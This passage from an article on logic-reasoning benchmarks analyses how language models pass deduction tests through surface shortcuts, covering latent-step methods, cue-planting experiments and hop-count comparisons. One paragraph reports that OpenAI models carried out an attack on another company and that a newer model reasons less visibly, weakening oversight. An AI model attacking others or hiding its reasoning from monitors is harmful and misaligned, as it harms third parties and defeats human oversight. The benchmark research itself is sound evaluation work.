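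These gains don't prove that the polarity habit was causing the errors, because combining the two judgments doesn't cancel the habit's effect. Suppose that "not" adds β to the score for False, and its absence adds β to the score for True. When the model judges "Bob is not green", the habit pushes towards False by β. When it then judges "Bob is green", the habit pushes towards True by β, which NAND counts as support for False on the original statement. The two pushes add up to 2β, an average of β per judgment, so the effect is as strong as before. The paper's derivation has the two pushes offset each other, which doesn't follow from its own assumptions.

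NAND cancels a constant preference for one answer, because a lean towards False on both statements adds equally to both scores. RoBERTa may well have had such a preference, since about 70% of its errors on RuleTaker were true statements that it called false. Averaging two judgments also reduces ordinary noise. The model answered False 64.6% of the time when it should have done so 48.8% of the time, and this direct count is better evidence that polarity swayed it.

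### RobustLR's contrast sets

An earlier study, *ROBUSTLR* (Sanyal, Liao and Ren, 2022), used contrast questions to test the language models RoBERTa and T5, the latter in several sizes, after fine-tuning them on generated theories with "and", "or" and "not". It made the questions by editing single rules in new theories. For example, if Charlie is tall and the rule is "Erin is kind, if Charlie is tall", the statement "Erin is kind" is true. If the rule becomes "Erin is kind, if Charlie is tall and round", the statement is unknown. Adding the fact that Charlie is round makes it true again, and then changing the rule's conclusion to "Erin is not kind" makes it false.

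The results below are for models trained on all three operators. The scores are weighted F1, which combines precision and recall across the labels and has a maximum of 1.

| Model | Held-out questions like the training data | Contrast sets |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-Large | 1.00 | 0.47 |
| T5-Large | 0.99 | 0.46 |
| T5-3B | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| T5-11B | 0.94 | 0.61 |

Three graduate students averaged 0.88 on a sample of the contrast questions. A near-perfect score on held-out data did not show that these models had learned what the operators mean. Negation was the hardest of the three operators.

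Sanyal and colleagues tried to test whether surface cues caused the errors by removing the Unknown label and training RoBERTa on theories that each had equal numbers of true and false statements. Features of the whole theory, such as the number of rules, then carry no information about the label. The contrast score rose to 0.83, still well below the held-out score, and they concluded that spurious cues were not the only cause. The conclusion is reasonable, but the control is weaker than they suggest. Balancing each theory doesn't balance each kind of statement, so whether a query is negated could still help predict its label. A model may also fail these questions because it misunderstands "and" or "not", without relying on any cue.

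RobustLR tested small, old models, so its results are now mainly of historical interest. Its method still works, and a generator can produce the edits it needs automatically.

### Latent steps that the answer does not need

Latent reasoning gives experimenters an obvious place to intervene, because each hidden step has its own position. Hao and colleagues introduced one such method, *Coconut* (short for "chain of continuous thought"), along with ProsQA. The model reads the question, then feeds its last hidden state back in as if it were the next word. It repeats the feedback step a fixed number of times before answering in text.

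Training starts with written solutions and gradually replaces their steps with latent ones. In the first stage after ordinary chain-of-thought training, one latent step replaces the first written step. In the next stage, two latent steps replace the first two, and by stage 6 no written steps remain. Each stage lasts five passes through the training data. Training scores only the remaining written steps and the final answer, not the contents of the latent steps. If the model learns to go straight from the question to the answer, every stage rewards it for doing so.

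Cui, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Latent Reasoning Methods Perform Under Weak and Strong Supervision?*, tested whether models use the shortcut on ProsQA. They trained GPT-2 and a one-billion-parameter Llama model. When they cut the number of latent steps, even to zero, Coconut's accuracy hardly changed.

They also added random noise to the latent embedding just before the model answered. The noise had a standard deviation of 100 in each of GPT-2's 768 dimensions, so its typical length was 100 × √768 ≈ 2,770. The latent embeddings had an average length of about 24, so the noise overwhelmed them. GPT-2's accuracy stayed at 97.8%, and the Llama model's stayed at 99.4%. Another table in the paper gives 89.0% with noise for what appears to be the same GPT-2 model, and the paper doesn't explain the difference, but either figure is far above the 50% expected from guessing.

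Cui and colleagues then made two changes to the training. The first keeps examples from earlier stages in the later ones, so that the model doesn't forget how latent steps correspond to written ones. The second, used in the early stages, scores the model only on the next step. The model no longer sees the final answer every time, which makes it harder to learn a direct route to that answer.

| Training of GPT-2 on ProsQA | Clean | With noise |
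|---|---|---|
| original Coconut | 97.8% | 97.8% |
| earlier examples kept | 97.4% | 94.8% |
| credit for the next step only | 93.6% | 93.8% |
| both changes | 93.6% | 4.4% |

With both changes, the answer depends on the latent steps. But a model that had lost only its reasoning should still get about half of the two-option questions right, so a score of 4.4% means the noise must have done further damage. It may have stopped the model from naming either option. Accuracy also fell with an ordinary written chain of thought, where noise on the last reasoning token took GPT-2 from 81.0% to 0.0%. The drop in accuracy therefore shows that the model needs an intact latent state to answer, but not that the state held the steps of a proof.

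The result for CoLaR, which trains latent states to match compressed versions of the written steps, is easier to interpret. Noise lowered CoLaR's accuracy on ProsQA from 77.5% to 46.8% with GPT-2 and from 98.2% to 60.9% with Llama. Those scores are near 50%, as expected if the noise removed most of the information needed to choose an answer.

In *The Illusion of Superposition?*, Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach (2026) removed the latent steps from Coconut models. They compared the probabilities of the two options, which always gave a usable answer. GPT-2 scored 99.0% with and without the steps. Three SmolLM2 models, with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters, lost between 0 and 1.0 points without them.

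Another check is to read off which concept each hidden state favours. In a model trained to write out its steps, the hidden states favoured the next concept in the chain first and the final answer only at the end. In the Coconut model, they favoured the final answer from the start. On PrOntoQA, the correct label already had about 93% of the probability before the first latent step. Its share fell to about 60% during the latent steps and recovered afterwards. On 17 of 500 ProsQA test questions, however, the model was right with the latent steps and wrong without them.

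Small models trained from scratch behaved differently. When Rizvi-Martel and colleagues removed the latent steps from a two-layer model, its score on a simplified ProsQA fell from 94.5% to 13.8%. This score is also well below 50%, possibly because of how the models were trained. They learned to name the concept reached after *i* hops when given *i* latent steps, so with no steps they may name something near the start of the chain.

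Cui and colleagues suggest that the fine-tuned models use a surface cue, citing ProsQA's simple and repetitive structure, but their experiments don't identify one. GPT-2 could instead follow the chain within its 12 layers while it processes the question. That would be real deduction, though not where the designers wanted it to happen. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't address this possibility.

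Contrast pairs, which are questions with the same context and options but different answers, could help show whether a model uses the shortcut. Cui and colleagues print a ProsQA question about whether Eva is a boompus or a gerpus, and the answer is gerpus. In the same context, Tom is a boompus and cannot be shown to be a gerpus, so replacing "Eva" with "Tom" in the query changes the answer to boompus. A model that picks the option mentioned more often would get one of the two questions wrong. For a fair comparison, the answer about Tom would need to take as many deductive steps as the answer about Eva, but the context states outright that he is a boompus.

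### Planting a cue on purpose

A tester who puts the cue into the training data knows exactly what it is. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025) did this in *Do Latent Tokens Think?* with Coconut and an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. They used two general question sets, MMLU and HotpotQA, neither of which tests formal deduction.

MMLU is multiple-choice. The researchers arranged the training set so that option C was correct about 75% of the time and left the test set balanced. Overall accuracy fell only slightly, and most of the effect was visible only in the wrong answers. About 70% of them were C, compared with roughly 30% for a model trained on balanced data.

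One experiment used HotpotQA, which has open-ended questions. Each training question came with an added passage that gave plenty of information about the correct answer without stating it. The model was then tested with a passage about the correct answer, with no passage, and with a passage about a wrong answer.

| Training | Passage about the correct answer | No passage | Passage about a wrong answer |
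|---|---|---|---|
| without passages | just over 60% | just over 60% | just over 60% |
| with passages | nearly 100% | 13% | nearly 0% |

The model had learned to name whatever the passage was about. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to Coconut in particular, because wrong answers that followed the passage rose from 20% after the first pass through the data, when the model still wrote out its steps, to nearly 100% from the second pass on. But the second pass also gave the model more practice with the cue. The experiment can't separate the two explanations because it had no comparison model that trained on the same passages and kept writing out its steps. It does show that a model trained with Coconut will rely on an easy cue when the training data contain one.

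A separate test compared written reasoning with latent steps. Llama 3 was trained on PrOntoQA, then given MMLU questions with its reasoning swapped between questions. With written reasoning, accuracy fell from 62.8% to 43.4%, and 52.8% of the answers changed. With latent steps, accuracy went from 60.9% to 61.0%, and 17.9% of the answers changed. The latent steps therefore had some influence on the answers but carried little that helped the model answer correctly.

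The planting method suits a synthetic logic benchmark well. A builder could generate a training set in which the matching sentence predicts the label 75% of the time, then test the model on some items where this cue predicts the right label and others where it predicts the wrong one. The accuracy gap between the two groups measures how much the model relies on the cue. This test shows what a model can learn from a biased generator, but a model that never trained on that generator may behave differently.

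### What written answers reveal about larger models

The models in these intervention studies are mostly small, because experimenters need access to their hidden states. Outsiders can usually see only the text that large commercial models produce. In *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025) gave logic problems to several large commercial models, including "thinking" models, which write a long chain of thought before answering. In one task, the model sees a formula built from "and", "or", "not" and "implies" and has to choose which of four sets of true and false values makes it true. The program that generates the formula controls how deeply it nests.

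OpenAI's o1 was right 100% of the time at depth 4, 73% at depth 8 and 35% at depth 12, where guessing would give 25%. DeepSeek's R1 also fell from 100% to 35% between depths 4 and 12. Malek and colleagues attribute the failures partly to statistical shortcuts and educated guesses, and partly to other causes such as copying errors and the build-up of small mistakes. Accumulated mistakes could produce a steep fall without any shortcut, since a model that gets each step right 99% of the time has a 37% chance of completing 100 steps without an error.

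The written answers show that "shortcut" can mean different things. In one problem, the truth of the whole formula depended only on whether "thrilling" was true, so a solver could skip a very long section in the middle. o1 noticed this logically valid shortcut, but it misread how the formula's parts were grouped, decided that two of the options worked, and picked the wrong one. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without its thinking mode, did something closer to using a surface cue. Asked for the negation of a long formula, it wrote "This is extremely complex, but I'll focus on the overall structure" and chose an option that looked about right.

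These findings come from reading what the models wrote, without any intervention to check them. A model can reach its answer some other way and then write a proof, even a valid one. The models also date from 2024 and 2025, and the five recent models that Canoğlu and Qara ran on PrOntoQA in 2026 made almost no errors with a chain of thought. Error patterns can't reveal much about a model that is nearly always right, so a tester has to use altered questions.

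### A model with two routes to the answer

Suppose a model can both follow the chain and look up the matching sentence. Both methods give True on the original wumpus item. If the tester deletes the middle link and requires a True or False answer, the model can fall back on lookup and answer True, which makes it seem unable to reason. On the contrast pair, where lookup gives no clear answer, the model can follow the chain and get both questions right, as if it never used lookup. Each test shows what the model can do under those conditions, but not which method it used on the original item.

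Interventions on hidden states give better evidence because they leave the question unchanged, but a second route to the answer can hide their effect. If noise destroys the conclusion that Fae is a tumpus and the model still answers True, it may have used lookup all along, or it may have switched to lookup only after the deduction failed. To distinguish these cases, the tester has to disable lookup as well, for example by adding an opposing distractor, and then apply the noise again.

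A model's mix of reasoning and shortcut use can also change with proof length. A model might follow the chain for up to three hops and rely on the polarity cue for longer proofs. It would pass every contrast pair with short proofs and fail the long ones, but an average over all lengths would make it look moderately good at reasoning at every length. Testing contrast pairs at each hop count would reveal the switch, provided the edits leave the cue unchanged at every length.

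## What shortcuts do to comparisons between hop counts

A model can use a surface cue as easily at 5 hops as at 1, so its accuracy need not fall as proofs get longer. When such a cue is present, equal accuracy at both depths is weak evidence that the model can chain five steps.

### Mixing a shortcut with deduction

A short formula shows how large the effect can be. Suppose that a model answers a share *s* of the items with a shortcut that is always right, and deduces the answers to the rest. If its deductions are right at a rate of *r*(*h*) on *h*-hop items, its overall accuracy is

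*a*(*h*) = *s* + (1 − *s*)*r*(*h*).

In the examples below, deduction is right 95% of the time at 1 hop but only 55% at 5 hops, which is little better than guessing between True and False.

| Use of the shortcut | Score at 1 hop | Score at 5 hops | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| never | 0.95 | 0.55 | −0.40 |
| on 80% of items at both depths | 0.99 | 0.91 | −0.08 |
| never at 1 hop, on 90% of items at 5 hops | 0.95 | 0.955 | +0.005 |

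With the shortcut on 80% of items, a 40-point drop in deductive accuracy lowers the score by only 8 points, because the formula multiplies every difference in *r* by 1 − *s*, which is 0.2 here. In the last row, the drop disappears. That pattern is plausible, since a cue is more useful to a model when the proof is hard.

The distortion gets worse if someone uses the score to predict performance on longer proofs. Suppose each step succeeds independently with probability *p*, so that a five-step proof succeeds with probability *p*⁵. Ignoring lucky guesses, a score of 91% implies that *p* is 98.1%, while the true deductive accuracy of 55% implies that *p* is 88.7%. The predicted success rate on a 20-step proof is then 69% using the score and 9% using the true accuracy.

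The shortcut doesn't have to be perfect. If it is right a fraction *q* of the time, the formula becomes *a*(*h*) = *sq* + (1 − *s*)*r*(*h*). ProofWriter's query-polarity cue is right 94.5% of the time, so a model that used it on 80% of items would score 94.6% at 1 hop and 86.6% at 5. The drop is still 8 points, but neither score looks suspiciously high, and the 1-hop score is slightly lower than deduction alone would give.

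### Why the scores can't separate the two

Each hop count gives one score, but the formula has two unknowns, *r* and *s*. A score of 91% at 5 hops fits a model that always deduces and is right 91% of the time, but it also fits a model with *r* = 0.70 and *s* = 0.70, or one with *r* = 0.55 and *s* = 0.80. Testing more hop counts doesn't help, because each one adds another unknown *r*. Even if *s* is the same at every hop count, scores at 1, 3 and 5 hops give three equations for four unknowns.

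If *s* is constant and the shortcut never fails, the shortcut doesn't change the ratio of error rates between two depths. All errors come from deduced items, so the error rate is (1 − *s*)(1 − *r*(*h*)), and the factor 1 − *s* cancels when one depth is divided by another. In the second row of the table, errors rise from 1% to 9%. Without the shortcut they rise from 5% to 45%, which is also a ninefold increase. A fall in accuracy from 99% to 91% therefore deserves more attention than it usually gets. However, the ratio is hard to measure, because 400 items at 99% accuracy contain only about four errors. It is also unreliable when *s* grows with depth. In the last row of the table, the ratio is 0.9.

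To separate *s* from *r*, a tester needs items on which the cue doesn't work. Removing the cue gives a direct estimate of *r*(*h*), and the original items then give *s* = (*a* − *r*)/(1 − *r*). The formula holds whether the model uses the cue on 80% of items and tries deduction on the rest, or tries deduction first and uses the cue on 80% of the items where deduction fails. Reversing the cue, so that it points to the wrong answer, distinguishes these two cases. On 1-hop items, a model that uses the cue first would score 0.2 × 0.95 = 19%, while a model that deduces first would still score 95%, since it uses the cue only when deduction fails. At 5 hops, the two scores would be 11% and 55%.

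Shortcuts can also distort rankings of models. Suppose model A is 55% accurate when it deduces 5-hop answers but uses the shortcut on 80% of items, while model B is 85% accurate and never uses the shortcut. A scores 91% and B scores 85%. If their 1-hop scores are 99% and 97%, A's score also falls less between 1 and 5 hops, by 8 points rather than 12, so A looks better on both measures. A scores higher than B at 5 hops whenever it uses the shortcut on more than two thirds of items.

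If both models use the shortcut equally often, their scores rank them correctly, but the difference between the scores shrinks. At *s* = 0.8, the 30-point difference in deduction becomes a 6-point difference in score. A sample of 100 items per model would easily detect the larger difference but could miss the smaller one.

### PrOntoQA's hop results

Saparov and He included the opposing distractor in their hop comparison, so the plain lookup rule can't explain the results. With invented nouns, text-davinci-002 did well at 1 and 3 hops. At 5 hops in top-down order, 54.5% of its proofs were valid, with a margin of error of about 5 points for 400 items.

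Saparov and He's description of this as a fall to chance would fit only True or False labels, because a model that wrote five steps at random would almost never produce a valid proof. If the steps are independent, a rate of 54.5% means each step succeeds about 89% of the time, so the model could deduce, but not reliably enough for long proofs. Two other prompting methods barely changed the result. Sampling 40 chains of thought and combining them gave 56%, and worked examples that showed a search with wrong turns gave 55%, each on 100 items.

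With true ontologies, accuracy held steady from 3 to 5 hops, which Saparov and He attributed to skipped hops. If so, knowledge about animals is a shortcut that helps more in longer proofs, which have more hops to skip.

Another possible explanation is that the model copied steps from a worked example. The generator has only three true ontologies, and it produces the eight worked examples in each prompt the same way as the test item. If it picks each ontology equally often, the chance that at least one worked example shares the test item's ontology is 1 − (2/3)⁸, or 96%. Copying would help more at 5 hops than at 3, since longer proofs cover more of the chain and so overlap more with each other. Under either explanation, the flat scores don't show that the model chained five rules from the context.

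### What else changes with the hop count

Even without a shortcut, accuracy may drop between 1 and 5 hops for reasons other than the extra inferences. A PrOntoQA ontology can have as few as three concepts, but a 5-hop proof needs at least five, so longer proofs have larger ontologies and longer contexts. The context grows from 8 sentences in the 2-hop Fae item to 18 in the 5-hop Alex item. The worked examples also get longer. In the 3-hop experiments with invented nouns, Saparov and He excluded four of the 400 prompts because they exceeded the smaller models' 2,049-token limit.

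Sentence order matters more in longer proofs. A 1-hop proof has only one rule, so its rules can't be out of order. In the top-down Alex item, the five rules of the proof are the 12th, 9th, 7th, 5th and 4th sentences, so each hop after the first requires a rule that appears earlier in the text than the previous one. A longer proof also has more forks where the model can take the wrong rule.

Context length can affect accuracy a great deal even when the number of hops stays the same. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) tested models on birth years without letting them write out any reasoning. When the question took one hop, every model scored at least 99.1% in a prompt without background text. When the year could be reached only through another person, most models scored close to chance, and only the largest, with 8 billion parameters, reached about 50%. Adding 500 tokens of background text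 removed most of their advantage over chance, although the question still took two hops.

Irrelevant documents had a similar effect on much stronger models. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, tested models from six companies on 41 questions about invented financial records. Each question was designed to need two to five linked look-ups, and the models could search the files with tools. On the 3-hop questions, all six models were 7 to 19 points less accurate when the folder held the full set of documents than when it held only the necessary ones.

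Sánchez calls the number of look-ups the "declared hop count", because it comes from the design of the documents and nobody has proved that every look-up is necessary. The comparison is also limited by the number of questions, since there were only seven 5-hop questions, which each model attempted three times. With the full folder, Anthropic's Fable 5 scored 71.4% at 5 hops and 68.0% at 4, a smaller difference than one answer would make to the 5-hop score. Repeating a question measures a model's consistency on that question but doesn't enlarge the sample of questions.

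PrOntoQA allows a much cleaner comparison. In the Alex item, the statement "Alex is a zumpus" starts a 5-hop proof that Alex is not hot. Changing it to "Alex is a wumpus" leaves three hops, and "Alex is a dumpus" leaves one. The rules, their order, the concepts, the context length, the query and its label all stay the same. Any shortcut that ignores the starting fact gives the same answer to all three versions, so it can't produce a difference between them. It can still shrink any real difference by the factor 1 − *s*, so the tester also needs items without the cue.

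### Two hops without a chain of thought

Researchers also use hop counts to estimate how much reasoning a model can do without writing it down. That question became more pressing in September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Semafor's *Astra kicks off AI monitoring debate* (2026) reported that the model appears to do less of its thinking in visible text. According to Fortune (2026), it has a looped design, in which information passes through the same layers repeatedly. Fortune also reported that some safety experts were alarmed because investigators had relied on written reasoning to reconstruct an earlier attack by OpenAI models on another company.

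In most of these tests, the model has to answer immediately, using facts it learned in training. This allows a shortcut that invented nouns prevent. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (Yang, Kassner and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of naming the country that hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. The model is meant to recall that she was born in 1984 and that the United States hosted the Games that year. It could also answer "United States" because it has often seen the country mentioned with the actress, or because it is a common answer to questions about countries.

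Their dataset, SOCRATES, was published in 2025 and contains 7,232 two-hop questions. To remove the first shortcut, they searched 4.8 billion public documents and kept only questions whose starting name and answer never appeared in the same document. Most companies don't release their training data, so this collection served as a substitute. To catch guessing, they asked each model the question again with the name removed, as in "the year the person was born". If the model got both versions right, they excluded the question for that model. They also excluded answers in which the model wrote out the intermediate step.

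The score is the share of correct answers among questions for which the model knows both facts separately. Without a chain of thought, GPT-4o scored 7.6% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 8.4%. With one, GPT-4o scored 92.8%. When Yang and colleagues built a similar dataset without the precautions, the average score with no chain of thought was about three times as high. They also found that for 85% of the questions in an older dataset, Compositional Celebrities, the name and the answer appeared together in a public training collection.

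The guessing filter probably makes the scores slightly too low. It removes only questions the model answered correctly, including some where the model combined the facts properly but would have guessed the same answer. This can't explain most of the gap between 7.6% and 92.8%, because the models got most of the remaining questions wrong.

The results also differ enormously between kinds of two-hop question:

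| Intermediate answer | Share of SOCRATES | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| country | 2.3% | 82.6% | 84.5% |
| year | 96.4% | 6.7% | 5.7% |
| all questions | 100% | 8.4% | 7.6% |

The overall score is low mainly because nearly all the questions have a year as an intermediate answer. If half had a country and half had a year, Claude 3.5 Sonnet would score about 45% with no change in ability. A comparison of two-hop and three-hop questions therefore needs the same mix of facts at both depths. Otherwise, the different mixes could account for the entire difference in scores.

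SOCRATES has no questions with more than two hops because Yang and colleagues expected models to get almost all of those wrong. They also avoided tasks with only two possible answers, since it is hard to rule out guessing. PrOntoQA has this problem because its labels are True and False.

### Longer chains and GPT-6 Astra

Newer models can combine more facts. One type of question asks which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Mozart died, and asking for another fact about that element adds a third hop. On such questions, Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy was 60% at two hops and 34% at three, compared with 9.7% and 3.9% for GPT-4. At four hops, every model in the comparison was at or near chance.

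Always giving the most common answer to a type of question in this set would be right less than 5% of the time, and the set avoids facts that people usually mention together. Claude Opus 4.5 got 99.7% of the single facts right and answered 96.8% of the full questions correctly when it could reason first, so its errors without reasoning come mostly from failing to combine facts.

The scores still depend on the set-up. Gemini's figures come from prompts with *filler*, a meaningless count from 1 to 300 after the question, which gives the model more positions to compute in. Without filler, it scored 46% at two hops and 18% at three. Gemini also has no setting that turns reasoning off, so the test forced an immediate answer and counted any response that included reasoning as wrong.

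If each extra link succeeded 60% of the time, the scores would be 60% at two hops, 36% at three and 22% at four. The first two match Gemini's results, but its four-hop score is lower, near chance. Gemini may have reached a limit on consecutive steps, or the four-hop questions may use harder combinations of facts. When the prompt supplied tables of the facts and repeated the problem, Claude Opus 4.5 answered all the two-hop and three-hop questions correctly and over 75% of the four-hop ones. Much of the difficulty therefore seems to come from recalling facts in the middle of a chain, which synthetic deduction tests don't require.

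GPT-6 Astra scored higher than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, on all four versions of one question. The question concerns a capital city whose airport bears an inventor's name. The model has to count the letters in that surname and give the element with that atomic number. Astra was right in all 20 attempts when the question named the capital, Belgrade. When it had to work out the capital from a description involving the Danube, it was right in 70% of 50 attempts. It was right in 62% of 50 attempts when the description started from Ulm, a city on the river, and in 20% of 20 attempts when the description referred to Einstein's birthplace instead of naming Ulm. Sol scored 30%, 0%, 4% and 0% on the same versions, in that order.

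Lengthening a question from the front is a good design because it keeps the final steps the same. But all the attempts concern one question with one answer, so a lucky association with that answer could raise every score. Most surnames have between four and nine letters, which leaves only about six likely elements, so 20% is no better than a guess among them. The difference between 70% and 62% is well within chance variation. The results are much stronger evidence of a large improvement from Sol to Astra than of an exact limit on the number of hops.

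*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon* used many more items and found no decline. It ran 1,000 N-hop lookup questions, with chains of up to ten links. Astra got every one right, compared with 63% for GPT-5.5, and the records showed no hidden reasoning tokens. In the mixture formula, a score of 1 requires either *r* = 1 or *s* = 1, so perfect scores can't distinguish perfect chaining from a perfect shortcut. If there is no shortcut, the scores show that Astra can follow ten links in this task, but not where it would start to fail.

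The same problem affected the larger project, which estimates how long a person would need for tasks that Astra gets right 50% of the time without written reasoning. Astra scored at least 98% on 10 of the 37 benchmarks, so the fitted curve was nearly flat. On the 31 benchmarks with short answers, the estimate was 150 minutes. It fell to about 19 minutes after the researchers added ten imaginary benchmarks of much longer tasks and assumed that Astra would fail them all, so most of that result depends on the assumption. Adding more hops to the lookup task would be a better remedy, because a generator can produce them.

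### Making depth matter

Nanda (2026), in *nocot-bench*, combines 20 sets of questions into a single score for reasoning without a chain of thought. Most of the sets come from generators, which produce the same task at several levels of difficulty. The chance of a correct answer at a given level is

*P* = *c* + (1 − *c*) · σ(*θ* − *b*),

where *θ* is the model's ability, *b* is the difficulty of the level, and σ is an S-shaped function that runs from 0 to 1. The formula has the same form as the mixture formula, with a floor *c* in place of *s*. The floor is the score from always giving the level's most common answer, so it can be measured from the answer key.

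This correction matters for hop comparisons because the floor can rise with depth. In a task that applies arithmetic steps to a number, the floor is 14.3% for two or three steps and 28.6% for six to eight. If a model scored 50% at both depths, its corrected score, (*a* − *c*)/(1 − *c*), would fall from 42% to 30%.

The floor covers only one very simple way of guessing, though. If models also use a better shortcut, the formula counts the shortcut's successes as ability or makes the level look easier than it is. *The NCRI domains*, a guide to the question sets, reports several such shortcuts and other reasons a set may not measure depth.

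| Task | What the harder items add | What else could explain the score |
|---|---|---|
| Follow changes to a potion's colour | more ingredients | searching a long table of rules, since the real chain is shorter than the number of ingredients |
| Follow edits to a bakery order | references such as "the item right after it" | understanding the references, since the number of edits stays at five |
| Find the most common result in a list of sums | more sums | stopping at the first result that appears three times |
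| Find the wrong distance along a trail | more statements | finding three statements that don't fit together |

The trail task closely resembles the case where *s* grows with depth. Checking groups of three statements solves a larger share of the harder items, so a model that only did this could improve as the nominal difficulty rose. In the list task, the generator never let a wrong result appear more than twice, so the first triple was a perfect cue. One of the later, harder levels removes that cue by changing the wrong results.

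A task about a configuration file comes closest to measuring depth. The prompt gives six settings and a numbered list of changes to apply in order, then asks for one final value. Some changes affect that value indirectly, for example by setting a new entry to 4 less than an old one, and the rest concern unrelated settings. In the two items printed in *The NCRI domains*, the relevant changes increase from three to five while the irrelevant ones stay at six. To save effort, a model has to work out which changes lead to the answer, whereas without the irrelevant ones it could simply apply every change in turn. The total length still grows from 9 changes to 11, so the comparison doesn't isolate depth completely.

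Another set has questions about what short computer programs print. A later version counts the steps each program executes, because a program can look complicated but execute few steps. For questions that join two or three facts, a panel of models first had to show they knew each fact, so a wrong answer points to a failure to combine them.

Nanda also required at least two models to score significantly above the floor on each harder level, which removed 12 of 24 candidates. Exactly one model had beaten the floor on each of the rejected levels. The rule excludes levels that provide little information about most models, but it can also hide how far the strongest model gets.

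### What a hop comparison should report

For each hop count, a report should give the number of distinct questions, the number of errors and a margin of error. It should give the model's accuracy alongside the score from always choosing the most common answer and the score of every surface rule the audit found, all on the same items. It should also give the model's accuracy on items where the cue is missing or reversed, because *r*(*h*) can't be estimated without it.

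Comparisons between hop counts should report the context length, number of concepts and sentence order at each depth, and preferably keep them the same across depths. The number of mandatory steps is more informative than the length of the gold proof. Models should answer the same questions, because leaving out different questions for each model can change their ranking.

Reports of tests without a chain of thought also need to state whether the model knew the separate facts, whether the prompt included filler or repeated the question, and how the tester prevented hidden reasoning. Nanda counts an answer as wrong if the model reasoned first, but treats a failed connection as missing data. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) compares each model with and without filler but does not rank the models, because some companies' systems don't let a tester write the start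 of the model's answer, and this may affect which responses count. Even when the model answers without visible steps, its score doesn't show where the reasoning happened, as the noise tests on ProsQA demonstrated.

With these figures, a tester could make a specific claim about depth, such as that accuracy fell from 96% at 1 hop to 81% at 5 hops on 400 contexts in which only the starting fact changed, while the best known surface rule scored 50% at both depths.

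## Adding distractor sentences that cancel the negation cue

Saparov and He's PrOntoQA generator removes the lookup cue by inserting one distractor sentence at a random position in each context. The sentence applies the queried property, with the opposite polarity, to a new concept outside the chain. For example, if the context contains "Every mammal is a vertebrate", the generator might add "Every insect is not a vertebrate". The distractor counters simple lookup but leaves other cues in place, including one that reveals the answer to every question.

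### How the opposing distractor works

The wumpus item looks like this with an opposing distractor:

> Each wumpus is a tumpus. Every tumpus is not opaque. Tumpuses are impuses. Every yumpus is opaque. All impuses are shy. Fae is a wumpus. True or false: Fae is not opaque.

The context doesn't imply that Fae is a yumpus, so the new sentence doesn't apply to her and the answer is still True. But a model using lookup now finds two sentences about opacity that point to opposite answers. If it picks one at random, it is right half the time.

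The distractor also disrupts the shortcut of counting occurrences of "not". As before, *g* is 1 if the last rule of the gold proof contains "not", and *q* is 1 if the query does. The distractor contains "not" exactly when the rule doesn't, so the two sentences together always contain exactly one "not", since *g* + (1 − *g*) = 1. Adding the query brings the total to 1 + *q*, which no longer depends on *g*, so counting "not" in these three sentences reveals only whether the query is negative.

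Counting every "not" in the prompt fares little better. Suppose the context has *m* other property sentences, of which *K* contain "not". The counting rule answers True when 1 + *q* + *K* is even, and the correct answer is True when *g* + *q* is even. The two agree exactly when *g* + *K* is odd. If the generator negates each property independently with probability *p*, then *g* + *K* is the number of negative sentences among *m* + 1, and the chance that it is odd is

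P(the count gives the right answer) = (1 − (1 − 2*p*)^(*m*+1)) / 2.

When the generator negates half of its properties (*p* = 0.5), the counting rule scores 50% regardless of *m*, the number of other property sentences. At *p* = 0.3, it scores 30% with no other property sentences and 48.7% with three. A model that reversed the rule would score 70% and 51.3%, so counting falls exactly to chance only at *p* = 0.5.

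Anyone who copies this design has to give the distractor the opposite polarity to the rule, not to the query. Saparov and He's description, in which the new concept receives the negation of the queried property, could be misread here. If the code reversed the query instead, the distractor would still oppose the rule in True items, where the query and rule have the same polarity, but it would agree with the rule in False items, where they differ. A model could then get every item right by answering True whenever the two sentences about the queried property disagree, and False otherwise. The Alex item, whose label is False, shows that PrOntoQA correctly reverses the rule: the rule is "Every dumpus is not hot", the query is "Alex is hot" and the distractor is "Every yumpus is hot".

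### Why neutral distractors leave lookup intact

If the added sentence were "Every yumpus is loud", the word "opaque" would still appear only once in the context. Lookup would still give the right answer every time, even if the generator added ten such sentences. The original Fae item already has five distractors, all neutral, and lookup gives the right answer there too. The number of distractors in a benchmark is therefore weak evidence of whether they remove a cue.

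A builder can easily lose this protection while adding more distractors, as PrOntoQA's successor shows. In its extended generator, Saparov and colleagues add a distractor rule for each hop of a modus ponens proof, plus a misleading starting point. In one item, Sally is a brimpus, and the proof uses the rules "Every brimpus is a grimpus" and "Each grimpus is dull". The distractors include "Brimpuses are vumpuses" and the fact that Sally is also an impus, so a solver has to choose between starting points as well as between rules.

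To avoid contradictions, the generator never gives a distractor rule a conclusion that uses a concept or property already in use. Every distractor rule is therefore neutral, and "dull" appears in only one sentence of Sally's context. This isn't a problem in the intended test, where the model has to write a full proof that Sally is dull. But if a researcher turned these items back into True-or-False questions by negating half of the statements to prove, a model could answer all of them by lookup.

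The README of *PrOntoQA-OOD*, the public code repository for both generators, lists options for the number of hops, the type of ontology and the order of the sentences, but none for the kind of distractor. According to the README, a separate branch, "v1", holds the code from the original paper. Anyone who needs the opposing distractor should start from that branch and check a batch of its output.

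### Cues that survive

The opposing distractor has a weakness, visible in two items that Saparov and He print. In both, the distractor's subject appears only in the distractor itself, while the real rule's subject appears in three sentences. In the Alex item, the distractor's subject is "yumpus" and the rule's subject is "dumpus". The other item asks whether Polly is angry. Its rule is "Each yumpus is angry" and its distractor is "Dumpuses are not angry".

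A model could therefore find the two sentences about the queried property, choose the one whose subject appears elsewhere, and compare its polarity with the query's. The published design implies that this *recurrence rule* is right on every item. The chain has at least three concepts, and each shares a sentence with a neighbour, so the subject of the real rule always appears at least twice. The distractor's subject is a new concept that appears only once. Applying the recurrence rule takes the same few steps at 5 hops as at 1.

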